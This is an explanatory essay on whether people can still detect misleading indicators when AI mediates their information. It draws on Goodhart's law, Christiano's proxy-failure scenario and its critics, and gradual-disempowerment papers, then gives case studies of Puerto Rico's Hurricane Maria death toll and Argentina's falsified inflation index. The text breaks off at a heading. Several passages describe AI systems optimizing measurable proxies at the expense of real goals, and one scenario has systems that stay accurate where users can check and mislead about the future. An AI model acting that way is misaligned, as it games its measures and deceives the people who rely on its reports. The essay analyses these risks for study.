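# Whether people can still notice that an indicator has stopped matching reality when AI supplies their information

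## What has to happen before a misleading number is corrected

An indicator is a number or rating that an institution uses to judge how things stand. Central banks consider the inflation rate when they set interest rates, health ministries use counts of deaths to plan, and politicians read survey results to learn what voters want. The ground truth is the state of affairs that an indicator should reflect. The two never match exactly, and most gaps do little harm. A gap large enough to mislead decisions is called a divergence, and it tends to last until somebody compares the indicator with the ground truth and gets its producers to change it.

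Most of the people who make such comparisons are journalists, officials and researchers, and they now learn much of what they know through AI systems. A reporter asks a chatbot for the background to a story, and a civil servant reads an AI summary of several hundred letters from the public. Both are using AI-mediated information, which an AI system has selected, summarised, translated or generated before a person sees it. Whether they can still notice that an indicator has diverged from reality depends on which steps in noticing it rely on AI.

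### A school test and its correction

Suppose a school district judges its primary schools by the average mark in a yearly maths test. The average mark is the indicator, and the children's ability in maths is the ground truth. For some years the two move together, because the obvious way to raise marks is to teach maths. Then the district ties head teachers' pay to the marks. Teachers start drilling the kinds of question that come up every year and dropping the topics that don't, so the average rises while the children get no better at maths.

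Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people or systems are rewarded for improving it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on how to oversee AI, includes teaching to the test among its standard examples. This can happen without anyone at the school cheating, though people sometimes do. The essay also describes the Volkswagen engineers who wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over, so the results were accurate only for how the cars behaved during tests.

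To find out what the children can do, a person needs ground-truth access, which is a way to learn the facts without relying on the indicator or its producers. A parent has some from seeing their child work at home. The secondary school maths teacher who receives the pupils the following September has more. For that teacher to get the number corrected, five things have to happen.

1. She meets facts that do not fit the number. Pupils arrive with high marks and half of them cannot add two fractions.
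2. She recognises the misfit. For this she has to know the marks, remember what such marks used to mean, and resist putting the trouble down to a long summer.
3. She documents it, say by setting a short test of her own, keeping the papers and asking colleagues at two other schools to do the same.
4. Other people believe her. The district may well answer that ninety pupils prove nothing, or that she has a grudge.
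5. The district revises the number, by changing the questions or by publishing a warning with the results.

A correction requires all five steps to succeed, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step succeeded four times in five, the correction would succeed about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If the first three steps each had an even chance instead, the figure would drop to 8 percent, even though people would be just as willing to listen to the teacher. These numbers are invented to illustrate why it matters which steps AI is used for.

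AI mostly affects the first three steps. Suppose an AI system now marks the pupils' exercises and sends the teacher a weekly summary. Whether she sees their work on fractions depends on what the summary includes, and she can't tell from the summary what has been left out. AI can also make it harder to recognise that an indicator is wrong. If the system used the primary school marks to describe a pupil as strong in maths, a teacher who checks the marks against that description is checking the indicator against itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, warns that people who leave planning and advice to AI may lose the ability to tell when a recommendation is inappropriate. The warning is a conjecture, presented there without measurements, but recognising a misleading number depends on that ability.

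AI can help or harm documentation. A tool that can mark nine hundred papers overnight would let a teacher turn a suspicion into a respectable study. The same tool may also produce a fabrication (often called a hallucination), which is a false statement, source or event presented as real. One invented paper in the teacher's file would give the district an excuse to ignore the rest. Belief and revision depend less on AI than on who would lose from the correction and who can force it, and institutions held back awkward findings long before chatbots existed. AI still has some influence on both, because officials can more easily dismiss a genuine document when convincing fakes are common.

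### Christiano's argument about repair

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best-known argument that this chain could break permanently. Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or raising reported life satisfaction, from goals that are not, such as preventing crime or helping people live well. Machine learning widens the gap in how well we can pursue them, because a system can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that move the measure, but it can't use trial and error on a goal that nobody can score. Christiano argues that institutions will therefore steer powerful systems by measurable stand-ins, which he calls proxies, and that these will stop matching what people wanted. For example, a police force that sets out to reduce complaints may improve its policing at first but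 eventually suppress complaints instead.

Christiano expects people to cope with this for a while by noticing the problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions, which is the correction process described in this section. He gives two reasons why the coping might stop. First, as the whole arrangement grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand the work to further systems that they also selected by trial and error and that also optimize for something measurable. Second, lawmaking optimized to look responsive could eventually succeed by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". Goodhart's law would then also affect people's ability to notice when a measure has become misleading.

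Christiano offers no data for this scenario. He still expects much of the public to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and he expects popular but poorly directed movements for reform. He also expects educated people to disagree in good faith, because for some time people really will be getting richer. In terms of the teacher's five steps, these people have met the facts and half recognised the misfit, but they get stuck at documentation. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives a reason for this. The statistics on health, security and satisfaction will look excellent because the systems are optimising them, so critics will have only a feeling to set against the figures that support the present state of things.

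Several critics doubt this scenario, and much of the debate is about how errors come to light. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues from history that new methods of optimisation often give silly answers at first, and that people notice. Its example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to a problem under linear constraints. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer prescribed, starting that evening. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds he relied on common sense instead. Dantzig told the story himself in a 1990 essay, as *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) records.

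People notice a misleading number when the result is obviously absurd and they read it before acting on it. If Dantzig's diet equations had produced a menu lacking a nutrient he had left out of them, no one would have noticed before the meal was served.

Clarke describes a case in which misleading numbers looked plausible. Police officers' promotions came to depend on CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. In one year, by Clarke's account, New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the true fall at about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are best treated as rough. The officers knew about the misreporting because they worked inside the process that produced the figures. Clarke worried that machine-learning systems in their place would be harder to see through. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher,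 objected in the comments that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains. He argued that replacing people one at a time need not make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would. Clarke largely accepted the point. But an officer can also expose misreporting without waiting for an auditor, for example by calling a reporter without the chief's permission.

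Richard Ngo, who wrote *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, raised a different doubt. He argued that organisations that chase flattering numbers should lose out to those that attend to reality. For example, a firm that pursues revenue growth above all else is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues growth it can sustain. This is a real safeguard for firms but a weak one for the producers of public indicators, because a statistics office does not go bankrupt when it understates inflation. Ngo grants something close to this exception. He writes that the worrying case is an organisation whose success depends on politicians who look only at what is easy to measure, though he thinks the pressure on politicians to do so is rather weak.

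The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agency failures, the losses people suffer when those they pay to act on their behalf fail to do so. Economists have seldom modelled agents more capable than their employers, which weakens his reply.

Christiano's most extreme statement on perception comes in his exchange with Ngo. He suggests that after an explosion of machine-driven growth, things might look fine to humans only because they could no longer perceive or act in the real world effectively. He offers this as one of two possibilities and is describing a very different world, so it is little evidence about whether a newspaper can expose a ministry's misleading number today.

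### Would people notice?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from particular proxies to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems gradually take over those roles, people will lose influence as they become less needed, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The paper's summary considers whether humans would notice this and coordinate to stop it. Its answer is "Not necessarily", because pressure on one part of society spills into the others. The paper argues that companies that gain by replacing workers will use the gains to influence governments and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

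That is a reason why people might fail to stop the process, but hardly a reason why they would fail to see it. A population could see it clearly and still fail to stop it. The direct answer therefore addresses only one of the objection's two parts.

"Gradual Disempowerment" touches on whether people could notice that an indicator had stopped matching reality, but it doesn't develop an argument about this. It says that GDP could keep growing, and the economy could seem to thrive, while less and less of the growth had to do with human needs. People might depend on AI for their news and analysis, and reviewing a decision made by AI might itself require more AI. For many of these systems, the paper acknowledges, "we lack external reference points" by which to measure how well they serve people. Its main proposal is to create more indicators, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of large corporate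 decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether humans can follow it. These would be useful, but each is also subject to Goodhart's law. For example, a parliament that wanted a good score for simplicity could pass short statutes and leave the substance to machine-written regulations. People would still have to check each indicator against what it is meant to measure.

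Later papers have mostly restated the point about noticing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to armed forces, where small losses of human control might go undetected until authority has already passed to machines, and suggests that longitudinal studies could detect them sooner. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) adds that systems that choose information for its power to hold attention will favour visible crises over slow structural harms, so the final state "would be invisible because it would be gradual". In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions pass the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments adopt the usual safeguards. These estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not based on observations of real governments.

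### What people can see for themselves

People learn many things directly, without an indicator or a summary, which is a fair objection to the argument so far. They know when they are hungry, when bread has gone up and when their mother is ill. They also encounter queues, power cuts and bad roads often and nearby, and can compare them with what they remember from last month. When official figures on such things are wrong, ordinary people tend to know, as Argentine households did with prices.

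People are unlikely to notice from their own experience that a rare harm has become more common. Suppose an illness that strikes one person in 10,000 each year becomes twice as common. Someone who knows 150 people well would expect a case among them every 33 years instead of every 67. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would see a case about every two and a half years instead of every five, and might put the increase down to bad luck. In a registry that covers a million people, the yearly count would rise from about 100 to about 200, an increase that chance would almost never produce. The change is therefore visible only to someone who can combine records on many people, usually the producer of an indicator or someone with access to the same records.

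Distance has a similar effect, since people in the capital do not stand in the queues of a far province. Slow changes are hard to notice from memory. Clarke notes that climate scientists did not agree until the 1990s that human emissions were changing the climate. Other harms are visible only in statistics, because a heart attack hastened by polluted air looks like any other heart attack. To learn that an indicator has diverged from reality in these ways, people rely on reports, which AI now selects and summarises. Personal experience would also fail to reveal the problem in the societies that Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues imagine, because people there would be prosperous and would correctly feel that they were doing well.

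Rivalry is a second safeguard. Newspapers like to catch one another out, opposition parties like to catch ministers, and foreign statisticians have no reason to protect a government's figures. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of Kulveit and colleagues on similar grounds. He argues that their scenario includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaves out interpretation, protest and political conflict. He finds it implausible that societies would not reflect on what was happening to them, and history supports him. But he also relies on the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that people respond to a situation as they interpret it, whatever the objective facts. His example is a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. This principle counts against his argument, because it means a society may respond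 vigorously to the wrong thing. It seems nearly certain that people will react to AI, but whether they react to what is actually happening depends on where their interpretations come from.

Rivals also need to get their information separately. A comparison is an independent check only if its errors don't come from the same source as the indicator's errors. If five newsrooms ask the same AI tool, and the tool relies on the ministry's press release, their five stories don't provide an independent check.

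Newspapers have never kept most people well informed, and an AI that reads every budget annex and foreign-language report might tell citizens more than the local press ever did. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes a strong version of this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes. He argues that gradual change leaves time to understand a problem and respond to it. If developers manage to build truthful AI, he says, leaders will have assistants that tell them plainly when they are heading for disaster, and they will want to hear it.

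Davidson then describes a way he could be wrong, though he thinks it unlikely. In this scenario, people stop wanting AI that tells them the truth. Most choose systems that play down the long-term danger, and they take warnings from everyone else as an attack on their status. The systems they choose are accurate wherever users can check the answers and mislead only about the future, which users can't verify from direct experience.

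Even a truthful AI system that people trust is limited by what people or instruments have recorded. If no one visited a clinic, a summary of everything written about it will lack what a visit would have shown. AI can greatly widen access to records that nobody has had time to read, but it helps much less where no record was made.

### False facts, missing facts and slow drift

The effect of AI also depends on the kind of error. Most fabrications are false facts, such as a wrong total or an event that never took place. A false fact is dangerous if nobody checks it, but it is the easiest error to expose because the checker knows what to check. A phone call or a look at the original document may be enough.

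Readers can't discover a missing fact by checking a briefing line by line, because every sentence may be true even though the fact that would have changed their minds is absent. Someone has to know about it from another source. The source horizon matters most in these cases, and a careful, accurate AI tool could do as much damage as a careless one by leaving such a fact out.

In slow drift, the gap between an indicator and reality widens in small steps. An index might overstate the truth by an extra half a point each year, while ordinary noise moves it by two points either way. No single year would look odd, but after ten years the index would be five points too high. To notice this, a person needs an old benchmark or an outside series, and a reason to make the comparison when nothing seems wrong. To provide that reason, the essay in Issues in Science and Technology recommends that AI regulators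 regularly review whether each metric still tracks what it was meant to track, and give major evaluation frameworks an expiry date. Goodhart's law often causes slow drift, as it did in the school district, and nearly everything that Kulveit and colleagues fear would also happen gradually.

Whether AI leaves people able to notice that an indicator has diverged from reality probably has no single answer and has to be worked out case by case. Four questions apply to any misleading number. Was the error a false fact, a missing fact or a drift? Was it noticed by someone whose job was to check or by someone who happened to be there? Did that person learn the truth by seeing it themselves, or from records, a survey or a source who talked? Would AI block that access, leave it as it was or widen it? When the case is older than the AI tools, the answer to the last question can only be a judgement,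 but the answers to the first three are matters of record and limit what a sensible judgement could be.

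## Puerto Rico's hurricane death toll, 2017 to 2018

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a United States territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and left the island without power. The government's death toll stood at 16 for almost two weeks, then rose to 34 on 3 October, to 55 in November and, as Salon (2017) reported, to 64 on 9 December. It stayed at 64 until 28 August 2018, when the government raised it to 2,975, according to Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria*.

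The 64 listed victims were probably all real, but the list was incomplete. Families, doctors and undertakers knew of many other deaths that hardly any official record connected to the storm.

President Trump visited on 3 October, while the death count was still 16, and told officials to be proud that they had avoided a "real catastrophe" like Hurricane Katrina. The low count also mattered to families, who could claim up to $6,000 in federal help with a funeral only if the authorities had certified the death as hurricane-related (CNN, 2017).

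### How a death reached the official list

A death counted toward the hurricane toll only after the Bureau of Forensic Sciences, a single office in San Juan, had confirmed it. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) explains that either someone brought the body to San Juan or an examiner travelled to it. In many cases, the doctor who signed the death certificate decided whether to refer the death to the bureau.

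Pilar Guzmán Ríos, who lived on a mountaintop in Corozal, needed an electric machine to breathe at night and a refrigerator for her insulin. Without power she weakened, her lips turned blue, and the ambulance her family kept calling for never came. Her doctor told CNN that he declared the death natural without seeing her body, because the road was almost impassable and a forensic review could have delayed the burial for weeks. He wrote "cardiac arrest" on the certificate. Statisticians call that entry a "garbage code" because it records the last step of dying but not what led to it.

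Guzmán's death was indirect, meaning that she would probably have lived if the storm had not cut off power and care. Sources disagree about whether the official count could include such deaths. *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, the George Washington University study that the government later commissioned, attributes the low count mainly to conventions that allowed only direct deaths, such as drownings and injuries from flying debris. But the government told CNN that indirect deaths did count, and its list included three suicides and a few heart attacks. Most likely the rules allowed indirect deaths, but doctors almost never reported any.

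Doctors had several reasons not to mention the hurricane on death certificates. Most had no formal training in filling them out, and some told the George Washington University team that blaming a hurricane felt subjective or might expose them to liability. Jaime Plá, the head of the island's Hospital Association, argued that people die of a heart attack or a stroke and that a doctor cannot determine that Maria caused it. The death registry had emailed him federal guidelines for certifying deaths in disasters, but he did not remember seeing them. *Dozens of Uncounted Deaths From Hurricane María Emerge in Puerto Rico* (Sosa Pascual and Wiscovitch, 2017) reported that by mid-November only three of the certificates that federal statisticians had analysed contained the word "hurricane".

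### Reporters who asked

The Centro de Periodismo Investigativo (Center for Investigative Journalism), a non-profit newsroom, challenged the death count about a week after the storm. The reporter Omaya Sosa Pascual opened her first story with Leovigildo Cotté, who died for lack of oxygen in the only shelter in the town of Lajas. The mayor had looked for oxygen but could not find any, and the generator never arrived. She concluded from police, mayors and sources in nine hospitals that the count was missing dozens of victims and possibly hundreds.

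Sosa Pascual (2017), in *Puerto Rico’s Public Safety Secretary Admits There Are More María-Related Deaths*, then asked Héctor Pesquera, the official in charge of the count, about Cotté's case. Pesquera thought Cotté would qualify as a victim and believed that more than 16 people had died. "We can only certify what we know," he added. The government was waiting for paperwork from the registry, but the hurricane had left only 22 of the registry's 42 offices open, and their staff were certifying deaths by hand.

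By mid-November Sosa Pascual and Wiscovitch had identified 47 further deaths after visiting only seven municipalities and asking about deaths there. The mayor of Yauco told them of 12 in the week after the storm, none of them on the official list. In Orocovis, 82-year-old Teodoro Colón, who depended on oxygen, died at home during the hurricane. His son-in-law walked four hours to town, but neither the police nor the funeral home could collect the body. On the third day ten men carried it out past landslides and a flooding river. No doctor or prosecutor came, and almost two months later there was still no death certificate, so even a perfect search of the registry would have missed him.

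CNN tried to reach nearly every funeral home on the island. About half of them, 112, answered, and they linked 499 of the 1,968 deaths they had handled in the first month to the hurricane. Funeral directors are not pathologists, and CNN (2017) acknowledged in a follow-up that some had felt uncomfortable making these judgements. But they see the death certificates and also talk to the families. One told the reporters about Quintín Vidal, aged 89, who died in a house fire a month after the storm. He had been using an oil lantern because the power was still off. Most of these deaths had certificates, but no database recorded what the funeral directors knew about how people had died, and nobody had compiled that information before CNN called.

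Mónica Menéndez, the deputy director of the forensics bureau, called the reports "rumors". She said her staff had visited cemeteries and funeral homes and not found what people claimed. Individual cases are easy to dispute. Juan Robles, who was 70 and had skin cancer, took his own life a week after floodwater filled his house. The bureau ruled the death unrelated to the storm. His son said Robles had been in fairly good spirits until the flood, but then woke each night screaming that the water was coming. The son also told CNN that the bureau's investigators interviewed him for half an hour and never asked directly about the hurricane.

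### Counting deaths without their causes

Excess mortality avoids disputes like these because nobody has to decide why each person died. It is the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected without the disaster. If 80 people die in a town in a normal autumn and 100 die in the autumn of a hurricane, the excess is 20, even if no death certificate mentions the storm. However, the method can't identify which 20 people the storm killed.

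The expected number of deaths is the hardest part to estimate. If a tenth of the townspeople moved away after the hurricane, and they were as likely to die as those who stayed, the expected number would fall from 80 to 72, and the excess among the same 100 deaths would rise from 20 to 28.

*Nearly 1,000 More People Died in Puerto Rico After Hurricane María* (Sosa Pascual, 2017) published the registry's totals in December. The registry recorded 2,883 deaths in September 2017 and 2,906 in October, compared with 2,367 and 2,357 in the same months of 2016. That is 1,065 more deaths, 985 of them in the 40 days after Maria. Within days, the New York Times compared daily deaths with those of the previous two years and found 1,052 more than usual over 42 days.

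These stories needed different access from the earlier ones because every death was already in a government database, and a reporter only had to obtain the totals and subtract. Registry staff told the George Washington University team that they had noticed daily deaths running well above the usual 75 or so, checked the certificates, and found that few mentioned the hurricane. José López, the only person at the registry who analysed these data, told Sosa Pascual that any rise above 15 percent calls for an explanation. Daily deaths had risen by 43 percent in the last ten days of September. Pesquera maintained that there was no anomaly and that the deaths were natural.

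The government stopped sharing mortality data that same month. In February 2018 the Center for Investigative Journalism sued for the full database, the death certificates, and the burial and cremation permits. It also asked to see the notebooks where registry offices recorded permits by hand. In June a judge ordered the release of death records. According to Courthouse News, the judge wrote that letting the truth be known would help thousands of families recover.

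Quartz, the Center for Investigative Journalism and the Associated Press (2018) used records from the newsroom's lawsuit to match the names of the dead to official causes of death. By December 2018, they had interviewed about 300 families, reviewed the records of nearly 200 more victims, and identified 504 victims. The hospital told one family that their relative had died of a lung condition. The family told the reporters that there had been no fuel to drive her to a hospital and that no hospital in her town was open. The official records included her diagnosis, but the reporters had to learn these circumstances from the family.

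### A survey and a model

Kishore and colleagues, a team led from Harvard, asked the government for mortality data, but it refused. They used a household survey, which did not need death certificates. They grouped the island's districts by travel time to the nearest city, then randomly chose districts from each group and about 35 households in each district. In January and February 2018, students visited 3,299 households and asked one adult in each who had moved in, moved out, been born or died during 2017.

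Those households had 9,522 members, of whom 38 died between the hurricane and the end of the year. That is an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the rate for the same months of 2016. Across the island, the increase implies 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

The interval is so wide because the sample included only 38 deaths. Chance can easily move such a count by about 12 in either direction (roughly twice the square root of 38). Each death in the sample represented about 320 on the island, so 12 more or fewer would change the estimate by about 3,850. Many readers saw the estimate without its interval. KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain*, for example, gave it simply as the number of people who had died.

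The survey also had biases in opposite directions. It missed the deaths of people who lived alone, because nobody was left to report them, and when Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this and for household size, the estimate rose to 5,740. But the sample was older on average than the population, which probably biased the estimate upward.

The students' household survey recorded information that no registry held. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity by the end of the year.

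The George Washington University team had access to registry data that others lacked. It fitted a statistical model to deaths registered from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality, and used it to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane. For September 2017 to February 2018 the model predicted 13,633 deaths and the registry recorded 16,608, a difference of 2,975, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. This team too had to collect some of its evidence by asking people. It learned of doctors' worries about liability, for instance, from 26 interviews about how people certify and register deaths.

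### Why the estimates differ, and why they all rule out 64

Other researchers also worked from the registry. Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard used monthly death counts going back to 2010 and estimated 1,139 excess deaths, according to Science News' *Hurricane Maria's death toll in Puerto Rico topped 1,100*. Roberto Rivera and Wolfgang Rolke of the University of Puerto Rico estimated between 605 and 1,039 for the first six weeks, according to Barajas (2018), in *Hurricane Maria's official death toll is 46 times higher*. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared the months after the storm with the same months a year before and found 1,650 more deaths.

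| Estimate | Period | Compared with | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa Pascual | 40 days | Same days of 2016 | 985 |
| New York Times | 42 days | Previous two years | 1,052 |
| Rivera and Rolke | Six weeks | Earlier registry data | 605 to 1,039 |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | 20 September to December | Monthly counts from 2010 | 1,139 |
| Health department | September to December | Same months of 2016 | 1,397 |
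| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September to December | 2016 death rate | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
| George Washington University | September to December | Model allowing for emigration | 2,098 (1,872 to 2,315) |
| George Washington University | September to February | Model allowing for emigration | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Cowan and colleagues | 13 September to March | Same months a year before | 1,650 |

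The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Six weeks of data leave out the deaths of the following winter, and the risk of dying stayed high through February for older men and for people in poor municipalities. Most of the remaining difference comes from how many deaths would have been expected without the hurricane. Puerto Rico lost about 8 percent of its inhabitants between September and February, so using the previous year as the baseline overstates expected deaths and understates the excess. Adjusting only for population size would lower expected deaths too much, because the people who left were young (their median age in the household survey was 25) and few people of that age would have died anyway. The George Washington model adjusts for age, but only in three broad bands.

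A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the university had publicised only the larger of its two scenarios, the one that allows for emigration. The commentary put the toll at about 1,100. People did emigrate, so the larger scenario is the better one, and Cowan and colleagues cite a review of the estimates that found 3,000 to 3,500 deaths after allowing for displacement. Given the methods, the estimates could still be wrong by many hundreds of deaths.

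None of this makes the figure of 64 plausible. To reject it, a person only needs to know that the true number is far higher, and the lowest number in the table is more than nine times as high. Even the imprecise household survey is enough. At the 2016 death rate, its sample should have contained about 23 deaths after the storm. It contained 38, and chance alone would produce that many well under one time in a hundred.

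The methods also had different weaknesses. The official count missed deaths because doctors did not record the storm's role, but excess-mortality estimates don't use the recorded causes. They do depend on certificates reaching the registry, though a lost certificate makes the estimated excess smaller. The household survey did not use death certificates at all, much as independent price collection in Argentina did not use the official index. All the estimates except the survey draw on the same registry, so they are only partly independent of one another.

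### What made the government revise

Governor Ricardo Rosselló ordered a recount in December 2017, shortly after the registry comparisons appeared. KFF Health News wrote that the government, "stung by the controversy," then hired George Washington University. Around the start of June 2018, the Institute of Statistics, an autonomous public body, sued the health department for death data, Fox News reported. Hours later, the department announced that 1,397 more people had died from September to December 2017 than in the same months of 2016.

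The official toll still stood at 64 in July, when a preliminary government report estimated 1,427 deaths, as Barajas notes. It changed in August, when George Washington University delivered its study. By then the government had held evidence of more than a thousand extra deaths for over eight months, so a lack of evidence can't explain the delay. The study gave the government a new figure, from an outside institution it had chosen itself. The university insisted in its *Statement Issued by Milken Institute School of Public Health* (2018) that it had worked free of any interference. The study's data and full method appeared in a journal only in October, according to the university's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018), so officials accepted the number before most outside researchers could check it.

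The government probably would not have ordered the recount so soon without the reporters. The registry's staff had seen the rise in deaths and had tried to get doctors to follow the federal guidelines, but the count barely changed.

### What an AI tool could have added

Today's chatbots did not exist in 2017, so we can only infer how one would have affected the reporting. A chatbot working from text published by early October could have given a reporter good reasons to doubt the official death toll. Researchers had long known that death tolls after disasters miss indirect deaths, and John Mutter, who had reviewed the deaths from Hurricane Katrina, told CNN that a storm as strong as Maria would be expected to kill hundreds. The chatbot could also have suggested comparing total deaths with those in earlier years and drafted the request to the registry.

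AI could not have found the uncounted deaths by summarizing published reports. Until Sosa Pascual spoke to people in Lajas, such a summary would have included the government's count of 16 deaths but nothing about Cotté's oxygen. A newsroom that relied on it instead of calling and visiting people would have lost direct access to the facts, though using it to decide whom to call might have helped reporters start sooner. Today's AI systems that can place calls might have sped up the survey of funeral homes, but they would have had trouble reaching families because households went an average of 41 days without mobile coverage.

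Once the records were public, AI could have helped a great deal by matching hundreds of family accounts to death records, transcribing the handwritten permit notebooks, and searching thousands of certificates for clusters of deaths among people who depended on dialysis or oxygen. The figure of 1,065 came from subtraction using the registry's totals and did not require AI. In Juan Robles's case, the complete forensic file would have given an AI tool only what investigators wrote down after an interview. According to his son, nobody in that interview asked directly about the hurricane.

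## Argentina's inflation rate, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government falsified its inflation rate, whereas Puerto Rico's death count was wrong because officials left deaths out. INDEC, Argentina's national statistics office, began publishing false figures in early 2007, even though almost everyone in the country saw prices several times a week. INDEC's own staff soon made the falsification public, and economists measured the gap between official and actual inflation within about a year, but the government kept publishing the discredited index until December 2015.

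### How the government took over the index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. Statisticians find out what households spend money on, weight each category by its share of that spending, and send people to shops to record prices. The inflation rate is the percentage rise in the basket's cost, usually over twelve months.

A small understatement of inflation adds up if it recurs every year. Suppose prices rise by 8 percent a year and the statistics office reports 6 percent. After nine years prices have doubled, but the official index has risen by only 69 percent. A pension that follows the index then buys about 15 percent less than it did at the start.

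Argentine inflation reached double digits in 2005, and the government responded with price controls and boycotts of some shops. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how the government also pressed staff at INDEC, the national statistics agency, to change their methods, for example by revealing which shops they visited and by using the controlled price of a product even where the shop had none to sell. In January 2007 officials suspended Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician who ran the index. In February they fired her and gave her job to an assistant of the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 percent in January to 0.4 percent in February.

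INDEC's employees told the public what had happened and began monthly protests. By May a federal prosecutor was speaking of serious irregularities. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series that outsiders could have checked, and in September it altered the inflation rate for Mendoza province before releasing it.

Bevacqua then led a think tank that measured prices in the capital using INDEC's old method, several provinces kept publishing their own indices, and private consultants began pricing small baskets of goods. These estimates put inflation about 10 percentage points above the official rate. They were not all independent, because Bevacqua's index seems to have borrowed some of its 2007 data from Mendoza and from a private firm. The government dismissed the estimates, saying the samples were small and unrepresentative, which was a fair objection to a consultant who priced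 a few dozen products.

### Cavallo's supermarket prices

The economist Alberto Cavallo met that objection with a much larger sample. For *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he used software that visited supermarket websites every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The layout tags around a price in a web page's code stay the same when the price changes, so the software could use them to find each price and copy it into a database, a technique called web scraping. The database held about 20,000 products per supermarket, including 781 kinds and sizes of milk in Argentina.

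Cavallo then calculated how much each product's price had changed since the day before and took the geometric average within each category. If one carton of milk goes up by 10 percent and another stays the same, milk goes up by 4.9 percent (the square root of 1.10 is 1.049). Multiplying these daily changes together gives an index for milk. To combine milk with bread, soap and the rest, he used the weights from the official index:

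S = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here I₁ is the index for the first category, w₁ is its official weight, and S is the index for the whole supermarket. Cavallo compared S with the matching parts of the official index, which cover food, drink and household products. Both indexes used the official weights, so a gap between them could not come from different assumptions about what Argentines buy.

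Online prices in Argentina rose by an average of 20.14 percent a year, while the official index for the same categories rose by 8.38 percent a year. Over the whole period, online prices more than doubled and the official index rose by 35 percent. Someone whose income followed the official index would have been able to buy about a third less at the supermarket.

This gap might have arisen because supermarkets raised prices faster on their websites than on their shelves, or because Cavallo's way of averaging exaggerated inflation. To check, he repeated the exercise in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where a fault in the method should also have produced a gap. In Chile, online inflation averaged 3.00 percent a year and official inflation 3.19 percent. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.43 and 29.38 percent, although he had to leave out the weights there because the website did not sort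 its products into usable categories. The Venezuelan result shows that the method still worked when prices were rising even faster than in Argentina.

The match was looser in Brazil, especially from month to month. Cavallo attributes this to the sample, since the Brazilian supermarket had only 15 percent of the market and sold in Rio de Janeiro, which makes up about 17 percent of the national index. By that reasoning, the match should have been close in Argentina, because the supermarket there was the country's largest chain and the online prices came from Buenos Aires, the only place where INDEC collected prices.

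The comparison with other countries can't rule out that the one Argentine chain was unusual, so Cavallo also tested a second supermarket, a small online shop with richer customers. He then built an index of only products that had been under price controls at some point, and a basket of 45 basic foods that copied the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. Each test still showed a large gap with the official figures. The cost of the basic foods rose by 91 percent online and by 31 percent in INDEC's version. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online cost of the basket jumped, but INDEC's figure hardly changed.

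The official rate rose and fell at roughly the same times as the online rate. Cavallo found that he could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the inflation he observed each day. He suspects that officials reduced the final total, which only a handful of people handled, because altering thousands of individual prices would have involved far more staff. The evidence that the figures were false doesn't depend on whether he is right about the method.

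### How far people discounted the official rate

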